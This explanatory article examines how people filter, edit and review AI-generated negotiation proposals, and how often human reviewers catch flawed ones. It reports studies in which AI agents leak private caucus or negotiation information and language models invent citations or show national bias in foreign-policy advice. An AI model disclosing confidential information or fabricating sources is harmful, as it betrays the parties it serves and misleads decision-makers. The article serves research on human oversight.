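# Human Review and Records of AI-Generated Proposals in Negotiations

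## What does AI negotiation support produce, and who sees it first?

AI negotiation support is software that helps people prepare for and conduct negotiations with other people. Some tools only summarise documents, while language models such as ChatGPT can draft a complete settlement. Companies use these tools for contracts, lawyers for disputes, and diplomats for treaty talks and peace plans. An *AI proposal* is any option, package of terms, settlement figure or draft text that an AI system generates for use in a negotiation.

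Somebody usually reads an AI proposal before the negotiators do. A *gatekeeper* is a person or body that decides which AI proposals go on to the negotiators, and in what form. *Filtering* means passing, editing, reordering or withholding those proposals. A gatekeeper can stop good proposals as well as bad ones, and the negotiators may never learn that a good one existed, so the choice of gatekeeper is hard to separate from the question of what record the filtering leaves.

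### The terms, in one dispute

A bakery owes a builder $20,000 for a new kitchen and refuses to pay because the ventilation does not work. The bakery's owner hires a lawyer to negotiate, while the builder represents himself. The owner is the *principal*, the person, company or government that a negotiator represents.

The lawyer estimates that going to court would cost the owner $14,000, including the judgment and fees, so the owner should refuse any settlement that costs her more. This $14,000 limit is her *walk-away point*, the value of a party's best alternative to a deal. The builder expects to net $8,000 in court after fees, so he should refuse anything less. Any settlement between those figures is better than court for both of them, but neither knows the other's limit, and each has a reason to hide their own.

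They go to a mediator, who is a *neutral*, someone who represents no side. In diplomacy, a conference chair or a secretariat often plays this part. The mediator meets the builder in a *caucus*, a private meeting whose content the other party does not learn, and he admits that he would take $9,000 if he could do the repairs in the quiet winter months. After a similar talk with the owner, she makes a *mediator's proposal*, a settlement that both parties can accept or reject. She proposes $11,000, with working ventilation by February. Even if an AI system produced the $11,000 figure, the parties receive it with the mediator's authority behind it.

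### From summaries to draft text

These tools' outputs differ in how much of the deal they settle if nobody changes them. The table lists them from least to most.

| Output | In the bakery dispute | What people still have to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Two pages on the emails and the inspection report | The issues, the options and the terms |
| Issue list | Unpaid balance, ventilation, deadline, warranty | The options and the terms |
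| Option list | The builder repairs; another firm repairs; the price drops | Which options to combine, and how |
| Ranked packages | Three complete deals, best first | Whether the ranking fits their interests |
| Settlement figure | $11,000 | Whether to accept it, and the terms around it |
| Draft text | An agreement ready to sign | Whether the wording means what they intend |

The order is a rule of thumb. Suppose the inspection report mentions that the bakery's own electrician cut a cable to the fan, and the summary leaves this out. Every later output then starts from the wrong facts, and a reader who has only the summary cannot notice the omission.

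Tools for climate diplomacy mostly fall near the top of the table. NegotiateCOP, the subject of BMZ's *Small delegations, big impact*, comes from data teams at three German ministries and the development agency GIZ. It helps small delegations analyse and structure the many documents in the UN climate talks. UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, reported it as a prototype at the COP30 climate summit in 2025. AGNES's *ClimateAction-AI*, a tool for African climate negotiators, goes further. Besides briefs and interpretations of draft text, it offers negotiation moves and short lines for a delegate to speak in the room. A delegate with thirty seconds to respond has little time to check such a line, even if it seems a minor output.

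### Three arrangements and their first readers

When one side runs a private AI tool, someone on that side sees its output first, and the other party sees only what that side decides to send. The person operating the tool can also end up filtering its output for their own team, even if no one assigned them that role. *Friend or foe?* (Cummins and Jensen, 2024) describes a negotiation exercise in which some teams had ChatGPT. A team that used it during the talks had to dedicate one member to the system, who then had to pass ideas to the lead negotiator, with what the paper calls inevitable distortion and awkwardness.

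When a mediator uses an AI tool, she or someone on her staff reads the output first, and the parties see what she passes on. The output can be as simple as sorted comments. Julie Hawke of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, for example, describes software that finds patterns in responses to a public consultation, so that facilitators can engage with the dominant concerns and still identify minority views. *AI and the Future of Mediation*, by Atalan, Jensen and Reynolds, draws on a workshop with mediators and technology experts to argue for tools that stay under the mediator's control. Other researchers have tried using AI systems as mediators.

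A shared tool takes input from both sides and returns the same proposal to both. In a 2020 test, Cummins and Jensen had negotiators who never met enter their preferences into a simulated machine. It calculated what it treated as the best outcome for the pair and sent the proposal directly to them, with no human in between, to accept or amend. Every pair reached a deal, in 2 to 12 minutes, and the least experienced were the fastest. Speed was the goal of the exercise, though, and it is weak evidence that the deals were good. Cummins and Jensen consider the conditions of their later ChatGPT experiment too narrow for firm conclusions, and the 2020 test deserves at least as much caution.

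Delegations can share access to a tool without sharing its output. Brazil's hosts offered all delegations at the COP30 summit a chatbot, which the summit's *Meet Macaozinho, an AI chatbot specialising in global climate change* presents as a way to track texts and retrieve precedents. If each delegation asks its own questions and reads its own answers, the chatbot works as a private tool, even though every delegation has the same supplier. A bloc can also share a tool among its members and keep it private from everyone else. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) describes a meeting in Bonn where negotiators from nine African countries used AI together to structure their priorities and find common ground.

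### The path of one proposal

Suppose the bakery's mediator now has a language model on her laptop. She first gives it the contract, emails, inspection report, and perhaps her caucus notes. Choosing these inputs is the first point where a person can intervene. If she types in that the builder would take $9,000, the model may return a figure just above $9,000, and an alert lawyer could guess why. The parties shape the inputs too, since both have told her what suits them. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* (2026) reports that a researcher at Harvard's Belfer Center counted intentional misrepresentation by the parties among the main technical problems for AI in diplomacy.

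Next, the system generates proposals, and the mediator can change the instructions, ask for more drafts or stop. She also has to decide what makes a proposal good, or leave that to the system. *Reflective Hybrid Intelligence for Meaningful Human Control in Decision-Support Systems* (Jonker, Cavalcante Siebert and Murukannaiah, 2023) distinguishes three principles of a fair outcome. Equity makes shares proportional to what each party invested, equality makes outcomes comparable regardless of investment, and need gives more to whoever needs more. An instruction to "propose something fair" doesn't specify which principle to use, and the three can lead to different figures.

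Suppose the model writes five packages. The mediator filters them by dropping two, rewriting a clause in the third and moving the fifth to the front. She then presents what remains, choosing whether the parties see one package or three, in what order and with what explanation, and whether to mention the software. The parties can accept, reject or amend what they see, and their response usually becomes an input for the next round.

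In a private tool, the negotiator may do all of this alone in a few minutes, with no visible break between generation and filtering. In a shared tool, the filtering step can disappear. In any arrangement, though, someone can instruct the system to avoid a proposal so that it is never generated. Nothing has then been withheld in the ordinary sense, and a list of rejected drafts would not include the decision.

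### Packages before language models

Researchers have worked on computer support for negotiation since the 1960s, and their systems typically computed proposals from numbers. Jonker, Aydoğan and colleagues (2017), in *An Introduction to the Pocket Negotiator*, describe one such system from Delft University of Technology. Someone negotiating a job offer first moves sliders to show how much each underlying interest matters, say family life against wealth, and then how strongly each interest bears on each issue, such as salary or days worked from home. The program multiplies the two settings and adds up the results across interests, which gives every issue i a weight wᵢ. It then scores a complete package b as

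U(b) = Σ wᵢ · uᵢ(bᵢ)

where uᵢ(bᵢ) rates, from 0 to 1, what the package offers on issue i.

Suppose family life counts for 0.6 and wealth for 0.4. Family life depends 0.3 on salary and 0.7 on home working, while wealth depends on salary alone. Salary then gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.58, and home working gets 0.42. A middling salary (rated 0.5) with the maximum days at home (rated 1) scores 0.71. The top salary with no days at home scores 0.58, so the program would rank the first package higher for this user.

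The program also scores each package for the opponent, using an estimate of the opponent's preferences. It then looks for packages on the *Pareto frontier*, those where no alternative would raise one side's score without lowering the other's. It suggests a bid when the user asks for one. The user can change any item in it and then makes the offer to the other party outside the program.

Aydoğan and Jonker (2023), in *Bidding Support by the Pocket Negotiator Improves Negotiation Outcomes*, had 80 students negotiate a job contract against a software opponent, once with this support and once without. The average score rose from 0.478 to 0.516 with support, but 18 students did better without it. When the three groups of students were analyzed separately, only the computer scientists showed a statistically significant improvement. The conditions also favored the software, because the students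 received a full statement of their own preferences and a sound estimate of the opponent's, and real negotiators seldom have either.

The program's designer had decided months earlier which offers would be easiest to make, which bears directly on filtering. Users could click only on offers along the estimated frontier on the program's graph of possible outcomes, though they could still build any other offer by hand. Aydoğan and Jonker describe this restriction as implicit encouragement, and the students made about six offers each on the frontier with support, against two or three without it.

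Jonker and colleagues chose to work with complete bids and "avoid free text interaction". This limited what a reviewer had to check, because every package was a combination of listed values and its score came from settings that the user had entered or could inspect. *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* (2025) continues this style of work with a computed mediator that asks the parties how much a package is worth to them, or which of two packages they prefer, until it finds a deal close to the Pareto frontier.

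A language model works from ordinary documents and instructions, and it can return terms that nobody listed. It might suggest that the builder supply a better fan in exchange for a year of free bread, which no slider would have produced. It might also write a repair deadline in clause 3 that contradicts clause 9. The text comes with no score to flag such problems, so a person has to read it to find them.

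### What recent tools have produced, and for whom

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has tried both approaches on the war in Ukraine. Its *Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator* uses the older, computed approach. The user assembles a draft from 20 fixed provisions on territory, security, the economy and justice, such as NATO membership for Ukraine and the return of frozen Russian assets. Symbols under each provision show whether Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe support it, oppose it or would negotiate. A chart tracks each party's satisfaction against a red line, below which that party would probably abandon the talks. An "Optimize Draft" button highlights the provisions that offer the best chance of improvement. The 20 provisions allow just over a million combinations, including contradictory ones in which Ukraine both joins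 NATO and renounces membership.

According to CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds*, policy specialists and people close to the negotiations filled in a survey that scored each party's satisfaction and flexibility from 0 to 10, and the team calculated the red line based on the concept of a walk-away point. Moscow's red line in the simulator is therefore an estimate of its actual walk-away point, which Moscow has good reason to keep secret. CSIS intends the tool for policymakers in Washington, Kyiv, Brussels and elsewhere, but its account doesn't identify any delegation that used it in talks.

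In the second project, CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination*, Ian Reynolds and Benjamin Jensen gave a commercial language model access to 333 peace agreements from 1989 to 2018 and 79 news articles about possible talks. They used retrieval, in which software looks up relevant passages and the model writes from them. After a series of preparatory questions, they asked the model to write three agreements. The minimal one had a ceasefire and a Russian withdrawal, with no security guarantees. The moderate one added a buffer zone, monitoring and Ukrainian neutrality. The most ambitious one included a mutual defence pact between Ukraine and Russia.

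Reynolds and Jensen judged that pact to be against Ukrainian and Western interests and told the model to write a deal more favourable to Ukraine. The new draft dropped the pact and left Ukraine free to join NATO later, but committed it to stay "nonaligned". The researchers note that it is unclear how these two terms are compatible. They had already reworked their prompts once because the early drafts handled territory inconsistently.

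This is a small example of the path a proposal takes, with two analysts as its first readers. They published the draft they disliked along with the one they had asked for. A delegation that received only the final version could not have known that an earlier one existed, or that someone had instructed the model to favour one side. Reynolds and Jensen recommend that diplomats and military leaders assess such drafts, and that teams document the sequence of prompts.

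According to UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency summarising an article in The Economist, users of the CSIS tool enter their priorities and a model generates a draft from an archive of 374 agreements. This matches neither the simulator, which has a fixed list of 20 provisions, nor the report, which refers to 333 agreements. UNIAN may be describing a later version. The difference matters when deciding how to review the tool, because a fixed list and a free-text draft can go wrong in quite different ways.

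In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association (2026) announced a Resolution Simulator that gives one party to a construction dispute a non-binding, AI-generated decision to use in planning its legal or negotiation strategy. Its product page, *Resolution Simulator*, also lists other commercial cases and gives August as the launch month. The user uploads both sides' claims and evidence, corrects the list of issues the system identifies, and receives an analysis followed by a simulated decision, all without a human arbitrator.

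One party uses the tool privately and submits both sides' arguments to it. The association that supplies the tool is a neutral body and advertises it as "neutral by design" because it weighs both sides' arguments. In the bakery dispute, however, the owner's lawyer would choose which of the builder's documents to submit, would be the first to read the result, and could decide whether to show it even to her own client.

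## How does filtering AI proposals change what negotiators agree?

Suppose the bakery mediator's language model returns a two-page settlement that looks finished. The draft cites a section of the building code on kitchen ventilation, and its opening paragraph states that the builder "failed to install working ventilation". It sets the price at $9,100, and its last clause gives the builder first refusal on the kitchen of the owner's second shop. Each of these items gives a gatekeeper a reason to hold back the draft or change it.

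### The faults a filter should stop

An AI proposal may cite a code section that does not exist. Language models state false claims as confidently as true ones. Nappi's *AI Mediation* describes how the Utah Court of Appeals sanctioned an attorney who used ChatGPT for a brief that cited a non-existent case. The judge and the opposing lawyer both have reason to look up a case cited in court, but in a private negotiation, checking citations may be nobody's job unless the gatekeeper takes it on, and an invented rule can then justify the price in a signed agreement.

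The sentence about the ventilation gives the owner's version of events. Her lawyer sent the mediator forty pages and the builder sent three emails, so most of the model's input described the fan as the builder's failure. If the builder signs, he will be admitting that the failure was his.

The evidence that models carry over the framing of a longer brief is indirect. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) warns that biases learned from human text would stop an AI mediator from being neutral, but this concern is about the model's training, not the documents in a particular case. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, cite more direct evidence from wargame research, where small changes in a prompt's wording led models to recommend different actions even when the meaning stayed much the same. A gatekeeper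 can check for the problem with little effort by cutting the two briefs to equal length, swapping their order and comparing the model's new draft with the old one.

The price is just above the $9,000 that the builder named in caucus, so it leaks what the builder said there. The closest evidence on such leaks comes from *MAGPIE* (2025), in which AI agents disclosed private information while negotiating with each other in simulated talks. Telling the agents explicitly what was sensitive lowered the leakage rate by only 4.1 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.1 and 5.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another language model judged what had leaked, and none of the agents was drafting for a mediator, so these figures are a reason for caution with caucus notes, not an estimate of how often they would leak.

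*Loyal Agents* (2026) cites an older test in which GPT-4 revealed private information in inappropriate contexts 39% of the time. The paper also notes that such tests measure whether a disclosure suits its context, while an opponent in a negotiation probes for anything useful. The safest course is to keep caucus notes out of the prompt, but the proposals then won't reflect much of what the mediator has learned.

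The clause about the second shop is outside the lawyer's *mandate*, the limits that a principal sets on what a negotiator may agree. The owner hired her to settle one unpaid bill. For foreign policy, *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (Pozniak and Sania, 2026) proposes checking whether AI-generated options are legally feasible and what obligations draft text creates. Responsibility would return to an accountable person at each step. Flagging the clause is better than deleting it, because it could still be a good idea and the owner might be happy to widen the mandate if asked.

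These checks need different knowledge. Anyone with a law library can look up the building code, but only the owner's side knows the lawyer's full mandate, and only the mediator and the builder know what the builder said in caucus. A gatekeeper who reliably catches one fault may therefore be unable to recognise another. Reviewers also miss some faults that are in plain view.

### The Sankary mediation

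The $9,100 would be a problem even if the builder hadn't confided anything. Later offers tend to move towards the first number proposed, an effect called *anchoring*, and people may give a machine's number extra weight because the machine has no client.

A reputation for accuracy would add to that weight. *AI Can Now Resolve Commercial Disputes* (Kluwer Mediation Blog, 2025) describes informal trials in which a language model with no special training predicted where two sides would settle. An editorial comment on the blog puts the predictions within 10% of the final outcomes. Even if that held up in a proper test, predicting where people will settle is different from judging what a claim is worth. If small builders usually settle for less because they can't afford a lawyer, an accurate forecast will reflect those lower amounts.

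*AI Mediation*, from the Program on Negotiation at Harvard Law School, describes how the mediator Myer Sankary used a figure from ChatGPT without showing it to anyone. The dispute was over the wrongful termination of a lease. The landlord wanted $550,000 from the guarantor, who refused to pay more than $120,000. When the talks reached an impasse, Sankary asked ChatGPT what figure to propose, and it returned $275,000.

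Sankary thought this was more than the tenant would pay. He kept the number to himself and asked the lawyers whether their clients would accept it, unseen, if they couldn't reach a deal on their own. The clients agreed, and the prospect of a chatbot setting the price sent them back to bargaining. The tenant eventually offered $270,000 and the landlord accepted. They asked for ChatGPT's number only after signing, and both were still satisfied when they heard it.

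The hidden figure could not anchor the parties directly. If Sankary had read it out, the landlord could have complained that it was $60,000 below the midpoint of their positions, and the other side could have quoted it. But Sankary knew the figure while he mediated, and he may have steered the talks towards it without meaning to. The two figures may also have come within $5,000 of each other by luck. This is a single case with nothing to compare it to, and people write up the mediations that succeed.

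### Leanings in foreign-policy advice

A draft can pass all of these checks even if the model that wrote it is consistently biased in one direction. A gatekeeper who reads one draft at a time has little chance of noticing such a bias, and the published evidence of it comes from tests that asked the same model hundreds of questions.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight language models on 400 expert-written scenarios about the use of force, intervention, cooperation and alliances. Each scenario offered a short list of responses, and the researchers substituted different countries for "Actor A" and "Actor B". The results varied widely by model. When the only options were to use force or not, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B about 45%, according to CSIS's *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions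 Benchmark*.

According to the summary in CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, all eight models also recommended more escalation when advising the United States, the United Kingdom and France than when advising China and Russia. In the 2025 version, which covered seven of the models, three recommended force more than half the time when advising the US and the UK in the two-option scenarios, but none did so for China, India or Russia. The countries didn't all face the same scenarios, but the researchers repeated the analysis using only the shared ones and got much the same result.

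Foreign-policy advice has no set of correct answers to check against, so those results can show that models differ but not which one is wrong. Choi, Choi and Jang (2026), in *Multi-Test Nation Bias Benchmarking of LLMs with Explicit Unbiased Baselines*, used a firmer standard, the voting record of the UN Security Council. They asked four smaller models to vote on 66 failed draft resolutions as each of the five permanent members. A model gained a point for supporting a draft that the country had opposed and lost a point for the opposite mistake. If only one of them abstained, the model gained or lost half a point. A score of zero would mean no overall lean.

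The models overstated support from the United States by 16 to 24.5 points and from France and the United Kingdom by 13 to 21 points. GPT-4o-mini understated support from both China and Russia by 30 points, while the other three models slightly overstated China's support and were within five points for Russia. A delegation that used GPT-4o-mini to sort packages by who would accept them could keep deals that the United States would reject and discard deals that China would accept.

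Choi and colleagues also took a resolution that had passed, told the models it had been vetoed, and asked who had cast the veto. Three of the four models named Russia most often. This is weaker evidence of bias, because Russia is often the most opposed of the five permanent members in the paper's voting data, which makes it a sensible guess. The headlines the models wrote about the failed drafts were only slightly slanted, so a gatekeeper who read only for loaded language would have found little to object to.

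All of these models date from 2024 or 2025. The tests covered votes, choices and headlines, and none involved drafting a package for two parties to sign. Pozniak and Sania screened 79,954 papers, mostly by title and abstract, and found only 12 that evaluated AI in statecraft or in a close stand-in such as the board game Diplomacy. They also warn that ministries buying from the same supplier can share the same failures. If both delegations use the same model, neither has a second opinion that might reveal the model's bias.

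### The agenda-setter model

The length of the list also affected the models' choices. Jensen and colleagues found that every model chose heavy intervention less often when a middle option was available. Their result is about AI models, but economists and political scientists have long studied how controlling the menu of options affects people's decisions.

In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) analysed public budgets. Suppose a school superintendent proposes a budget that voters can only approve or reject. If they reject it, a fallback budget set by law takes effect. The superintendent, called the *agenda setter*, wants as much money as possible and knows what the voters want. Because nobody else can propose a budget, the voters must choose between the superintendent's proposal and the fallback, and they never vote on the budget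 they would most like.

The worse the fallback is for the deciding voter, the more spending the setter can get her to accept. Suppose a town's deciding voter wants to spend $10 million on schools and dislikes overspending exactly as much as underspending. If the fallback is $8 million, she will accept up to $12 million, because both figures miss her ideal by $2 million. If the fallback is $4 million, she will accept up to $16 million. If rejection would close the schools, she will accept $20 million, twice what she wants.

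Romer and Rosenthal concluded that voters can be better off if the superintendent may raise some tax without asking them, because that lifts the fallback above zero and weakens the threat. They also proposed a test in Oregon, where a district's fallback depended on a base figure from 1916. They predicted that, other things being equal, districts with a low base would have larger school budgets. They were still developing the test when they published.

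Rosenthal (2012) later wrote in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. Negotiators have more freedom than the voters in it, since they can usually make a counteroffer. But they compare a proposal with their walk-away point, much as the voters compare one with the fallback budget. Sankary's clients had in effect replaced their walk-away point with a number they couldn't see.

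### Six packages and two gatekeepers

Suppose an AI system produces six packages for a supply contract between companies A and B. The scores are in thousands of dollars, so they can be added. Both companies have a walk-away point of 40.

| Package | Worth to A | Worth to B | Total | Even-handed gatekeeper | Gatekeeper who favours A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 80 | 45 | 125 | Passes | Passes |
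| P2 | 70 | 60 | 130 | Passes | Withholds |
| P3 | 60 | 70 | 130 | Passes | Withholds |
| P4 | 45 | 80 | 125 | Passes | Withholds |
| P5 | 55 | 50 | 105 | Withholds | Withholds |
| P6 | 85 | 30 | 115 | Withholds | Passes |

The even-handed gatekeeper drops P6 because B would refuse it, as 30 is less than 40. She drops P5 because P2 is better for both companies. Switching between any two of the remaining four would help one company and hurt the other, so she has no neutral reason to remove any of them and leaves the choice to the negotiators.

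The gatekeeper who favours A lets through only P1 and P6. B rejects P6, so P1 looks like the only possible deal. It beats B's walk-away point by 5, so B accepts and gets 45. The total is 125, compared with 130 under P2 or P3. A gets 10 more than it would under P2, and B gets 15 less.

P6 had no chance of being accepted, but it is useful to this gatekeeper because it makes B appear to have had a choice. It also makes P1 look generous by comparison, since P6 is worth only 30.

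The two companies together lose only 5, but the total is a poor measure of what went wrong. Without any filtering, they might have settled on P5, which is worth 105 in total. The slanted selection yields 20 more than that, yet B would have been better off with P5. A gatekeeper could truthfully claim to have improved on the unfiltered result while moving nearly all the gains to A.

B's walk-away point limits how much A can gain from filtering, just as the fallback budget limits the superintendent. If B's best alternative were worth only 25, the gatekeeper could pass P6 alone and A would get 85. If it were worth 50, B would refuse P1, and A's best deal would be P2. B can therefore protect itself by improving its alternatives before the talks begin. It can also make a counteroffer, but only if it suspects that a package like P2 exists, and it may have turned to an AI system because nobody had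 thought of one. B would need a record of the other four proposals to see what it missed.

Parties can manipulate an honest gatekeeper too. The even-handed gatekeeper needs to know B's walk-away point in order to drop P6. If B falsely claims that its walk-away point is 65, she will remove P1 and P2 as unacceptable to B, and A will see only the two packages that suit B best.

### Editing and ordering

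A gatekeeper can produce the same result by editing proposals instead of withholding them. Suppose P2, P3, P4 and P5 each include A's guarantee to deliver on time, which is worth 20, 30, 40 and 10 to B respectively. The gatekeeper changes "shall deliver by 1 March" to "shall endeavour to deliver by 1 March" in all four, so each package is now worth only 40 to B. All six packages still reach the negotiators, but P1, at 45, is now B's best option. If B misses the edit, it may do worse by signing P4, which it believes is worth 80 but is now worth 40.

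The order of the proposals can change what negotiators agree, even without an edit. Suppose B's negotiator is short of time, reads from the top and takes the first package that beats her walk-away point. She stops at 45 if the list begins with P6 and P1, but at 80 if it begins with P4. Not everyone reads like that, but presentation did affect the Pocket Negotiator's users, who favoured the offers that were easiest to click.

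In a majority vote, order can do even more. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, give an example with four policies, in which a chair likes w best, then x, y and z. The three voters rank them as follows:

- Voter 1: z, w, x, y
- Voter 2: x, y, z, w
- Voter 3: y, z, w, x

The current policy is z. The chair first proposes y, which beats z with the support of voters 2 and 3. She then proposes x, which beats y with voters 1 and 2, and finally w, which beats x with voters 1 and 3. The chair now has her favourite policy, w, although all three voters prefer the original policy, z. Ali and colleagues show that this strategy works even when the voters anticipate it, provided that the chair has enough rounds and can adapt each proposal to the result of the previous vote.

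This result doesn't apply directly to a deal between two companies, because either one can veto the deal. No sequence of proposals can push a well-informed B below 40, though the order can still affect how far above 40 B ends up. The result fits a body that decides by majority better, but there it depends on a deadline. Other researchers cited by Ali and colleagues found that a chair has much less power when voters can reopen the question indefinitely, so a chair who wants a particular text has a reason to announce a closing date.

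## How well do human reviewers catch bad AI proposals?

The *catch rate* is the share of flawed proposals that a reviewer stops, and the *false rejection rate* is the share of sound proposals that the reviewer stops. Judging a reviewer requires both rates, because one who stopped every proposal would have a perfect catch rate but would also reject every sound proposal.

### The arithmetic of review

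Suppose an AI system drafts 200 proposals over a long trade negotiation, and 20 of them have a serious flaw. A reviewer who catches 70% of the flawed proposals and wrongly rejects 10% of the 180 sound ones stops 14 flawed proposals and 18 sound ones. If she comes to trust the system too much, she might catch only 40% of the flawed ones.

| | No review | Catch rate 70% | Catch rate 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
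| Flawed proposals stopped | 0 | 14 | 8 |
| Sound proposals stopped | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Proposals passed | 200 | 168 | 174 |
| Flawed among those passed | 20 (10%) | 6 (3.6%) | 12 (6.9%) |

In general, if p is the share of proposals with a flaw, c the catch rate and f the false rejection rate, the flawed share after review is

p(1 − c) / [p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The negotiators would have trouble noticing the decline. The over-trusting reviewer still stops 26 proposals, against 32 before, and looks nearly as busy.

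Even the better reviewer catches only 14 flawed proposals while losing 18 sound ones. Her review is worthwhile if accepting a flawed proposal does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as losing a sound one. At a catch rate of 40%, it would have to do more than 2.25 times as much harm. These ratios don't account for the time she spends reviewing.

When the AI system is more reliable, reviewers stop more sound proposals for each flawed one they catch. If only 10 of the 200 proposals are flawed, the better reviewer stops 7 of them and 19 sound ones. The system's remaining flaws may also be harder to see. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) raised with its workshop participants the problem that organisations only use AI systems that are very good at their task, which leaves an overseer little to find.

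### Too much trust and too little

*Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, lowers the catch rate. The opposite tendency, *algorithm aversion*, means rejecting good advice because it came from a machine, which raises the false rejection rate. People often become more averse after they see an algorithm make a mistake, even if it outperforms humans overall. The title of one 2025 experiment, *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, describes a case of aversion.

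The two tendencies can occur together. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) found that physicians trusted some incorrect outputs and distrusted some correct ones. The bakery's mediator might accept an invented section of the building code because the citation looks proper, then strike out a year of free bread because it sounds like a chatbot's idea.

### Trials with faulty advice

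Many of the recent trials come from medicine, where researchers can compare an answer with a known diagnosis. In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the other group scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The scores cover all six cases, so the difference on the three faulty ones was probably larger.

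*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) came closer to measuring a catch rate than a diagnostic score does. Twelve experts with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos on their own, then saw an AI system's scores and reasons. The researchers had changed 26 of those scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the experts that the AI could be wrong, but didn't mention planted errors. The experts then rated how far they agreed with each score. If one planted error and one sound score were chosen at random, these ratings would identify the planted error about 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The experts therefore noticed bad scores better than chance but far from perfectly. The 77% figure isn't itself a catch rate, because it reflects false rejections as well as catches.

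The advice still helped on items where the researchers had not altered it. The experts' average scoring error on those items fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points, although the person who set the reference scores had also read the AI's comments.

The catch rate also depends heavily on the kind of flaw. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures against tables from company reports. The workers read that an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them by hand, with errors modelled on those of real language models. The workers caught 82% of errors such as confused digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that did not fit a definition, even though the definitions appeared at the bottom of every screen.

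Another table had a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of the workers accepted it, a false rejection rate of 79%. In the bakery's draft, a wrong inspection date resembles a confused digit. The clause about the second shop is more like a broken definition, because each word may be fine and only a reader who knows the limits of the lawyer's mandate can see the problem.

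Citations seem to help reviewers when an AI system's advice is sound and mislead them when it is bad. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, had 46 dermatology physicians answer 16 questions each, before and after seeing an AI system's answer and sources. The study used the system's own errors rather than planted ones. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a physician had been right and the system was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 31 of 48 cases. Physicians did so in 23 of the 25 cases where none of the sources seemed to support the system's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one did.

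The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the sources themselves, so those who already found an answer convincing may have read its sources generously. Still, the result suggests that checking only whether a cited code section exists is not enough. Citing a real section that says something slightly different from the draft's claim may be a more dangerous error than citing one that doesn't exist.

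For their 2026 study, *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 members of the public reasoning puzzles and a chatbot secretly set to answer some correctly and others wrongly. In the first experiment, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without AI when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the chatbot also raised people's confidence, even after errors. Kyle Orland's article *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* reports that participants accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. The puzzles have tempting wrong answers even without a chatbot, so these figures may overstate how often people would miss errors in ordinary documents.

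Specialists with good evidence can do much better. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and only 12 met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. A pathologist can check the AI's answer against the tissue sample, but a mediator has no comparable evidence of what price is fair.

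*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) studied real work, with no planted errors. In three experiments run by a person and several AI agents, the person caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the subordinate agents' errors. These shares don't depend only on the person's ability to catch errors, because another agent could fix an error before the person could see it. The agents often found problems in code and logs, and the person helped by noticing results that made no scientific sense.

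### Filtering good offers in a bargaining game

In the experiment closest to a real negotiation, one problem was that players rejected good advice. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each player privately valued the colours differently, so a well-chosen trade could leave both sides better off. In one game, an AI adviser suggested offers that the player could send, change or ignore. In another, players could hand a turn to an AI delegate, which made the offer without asking for approval.

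In the adviser game, accepted trades that began with AI help averaged a joint gain of 3.20, compared with 2.68 for trades that players devised alone. Yet the groups with an adviser did no better overall than groups in an earlier study without AI. The groups without AI averaged 0.537 on a scale where 1 is the best possible total, and groups with the delegate scored 0.084 higher. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference between the adviser and delegate groups to a "human filter", in which players changed or ignored good suggestions and went back to cautious trades. When asked which version they would use again, 44% of players chose the adviser and 19% chose the delegate.

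The delegate's advantage is weak evidence, since it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.10). Players also had only 60 seconds to make an offer, and the AI took more than ten of those seconds to respond, which left users of the adviser little time to read and revise. Most importantly for gatekeeping, the researchers planted no bad offers, so the experiment could measure the value lost through filtering but show little about the losses filtering prevents. Real negotiators may also refuse a trade for reasons that chip values don't capture.

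### Earlier evidence

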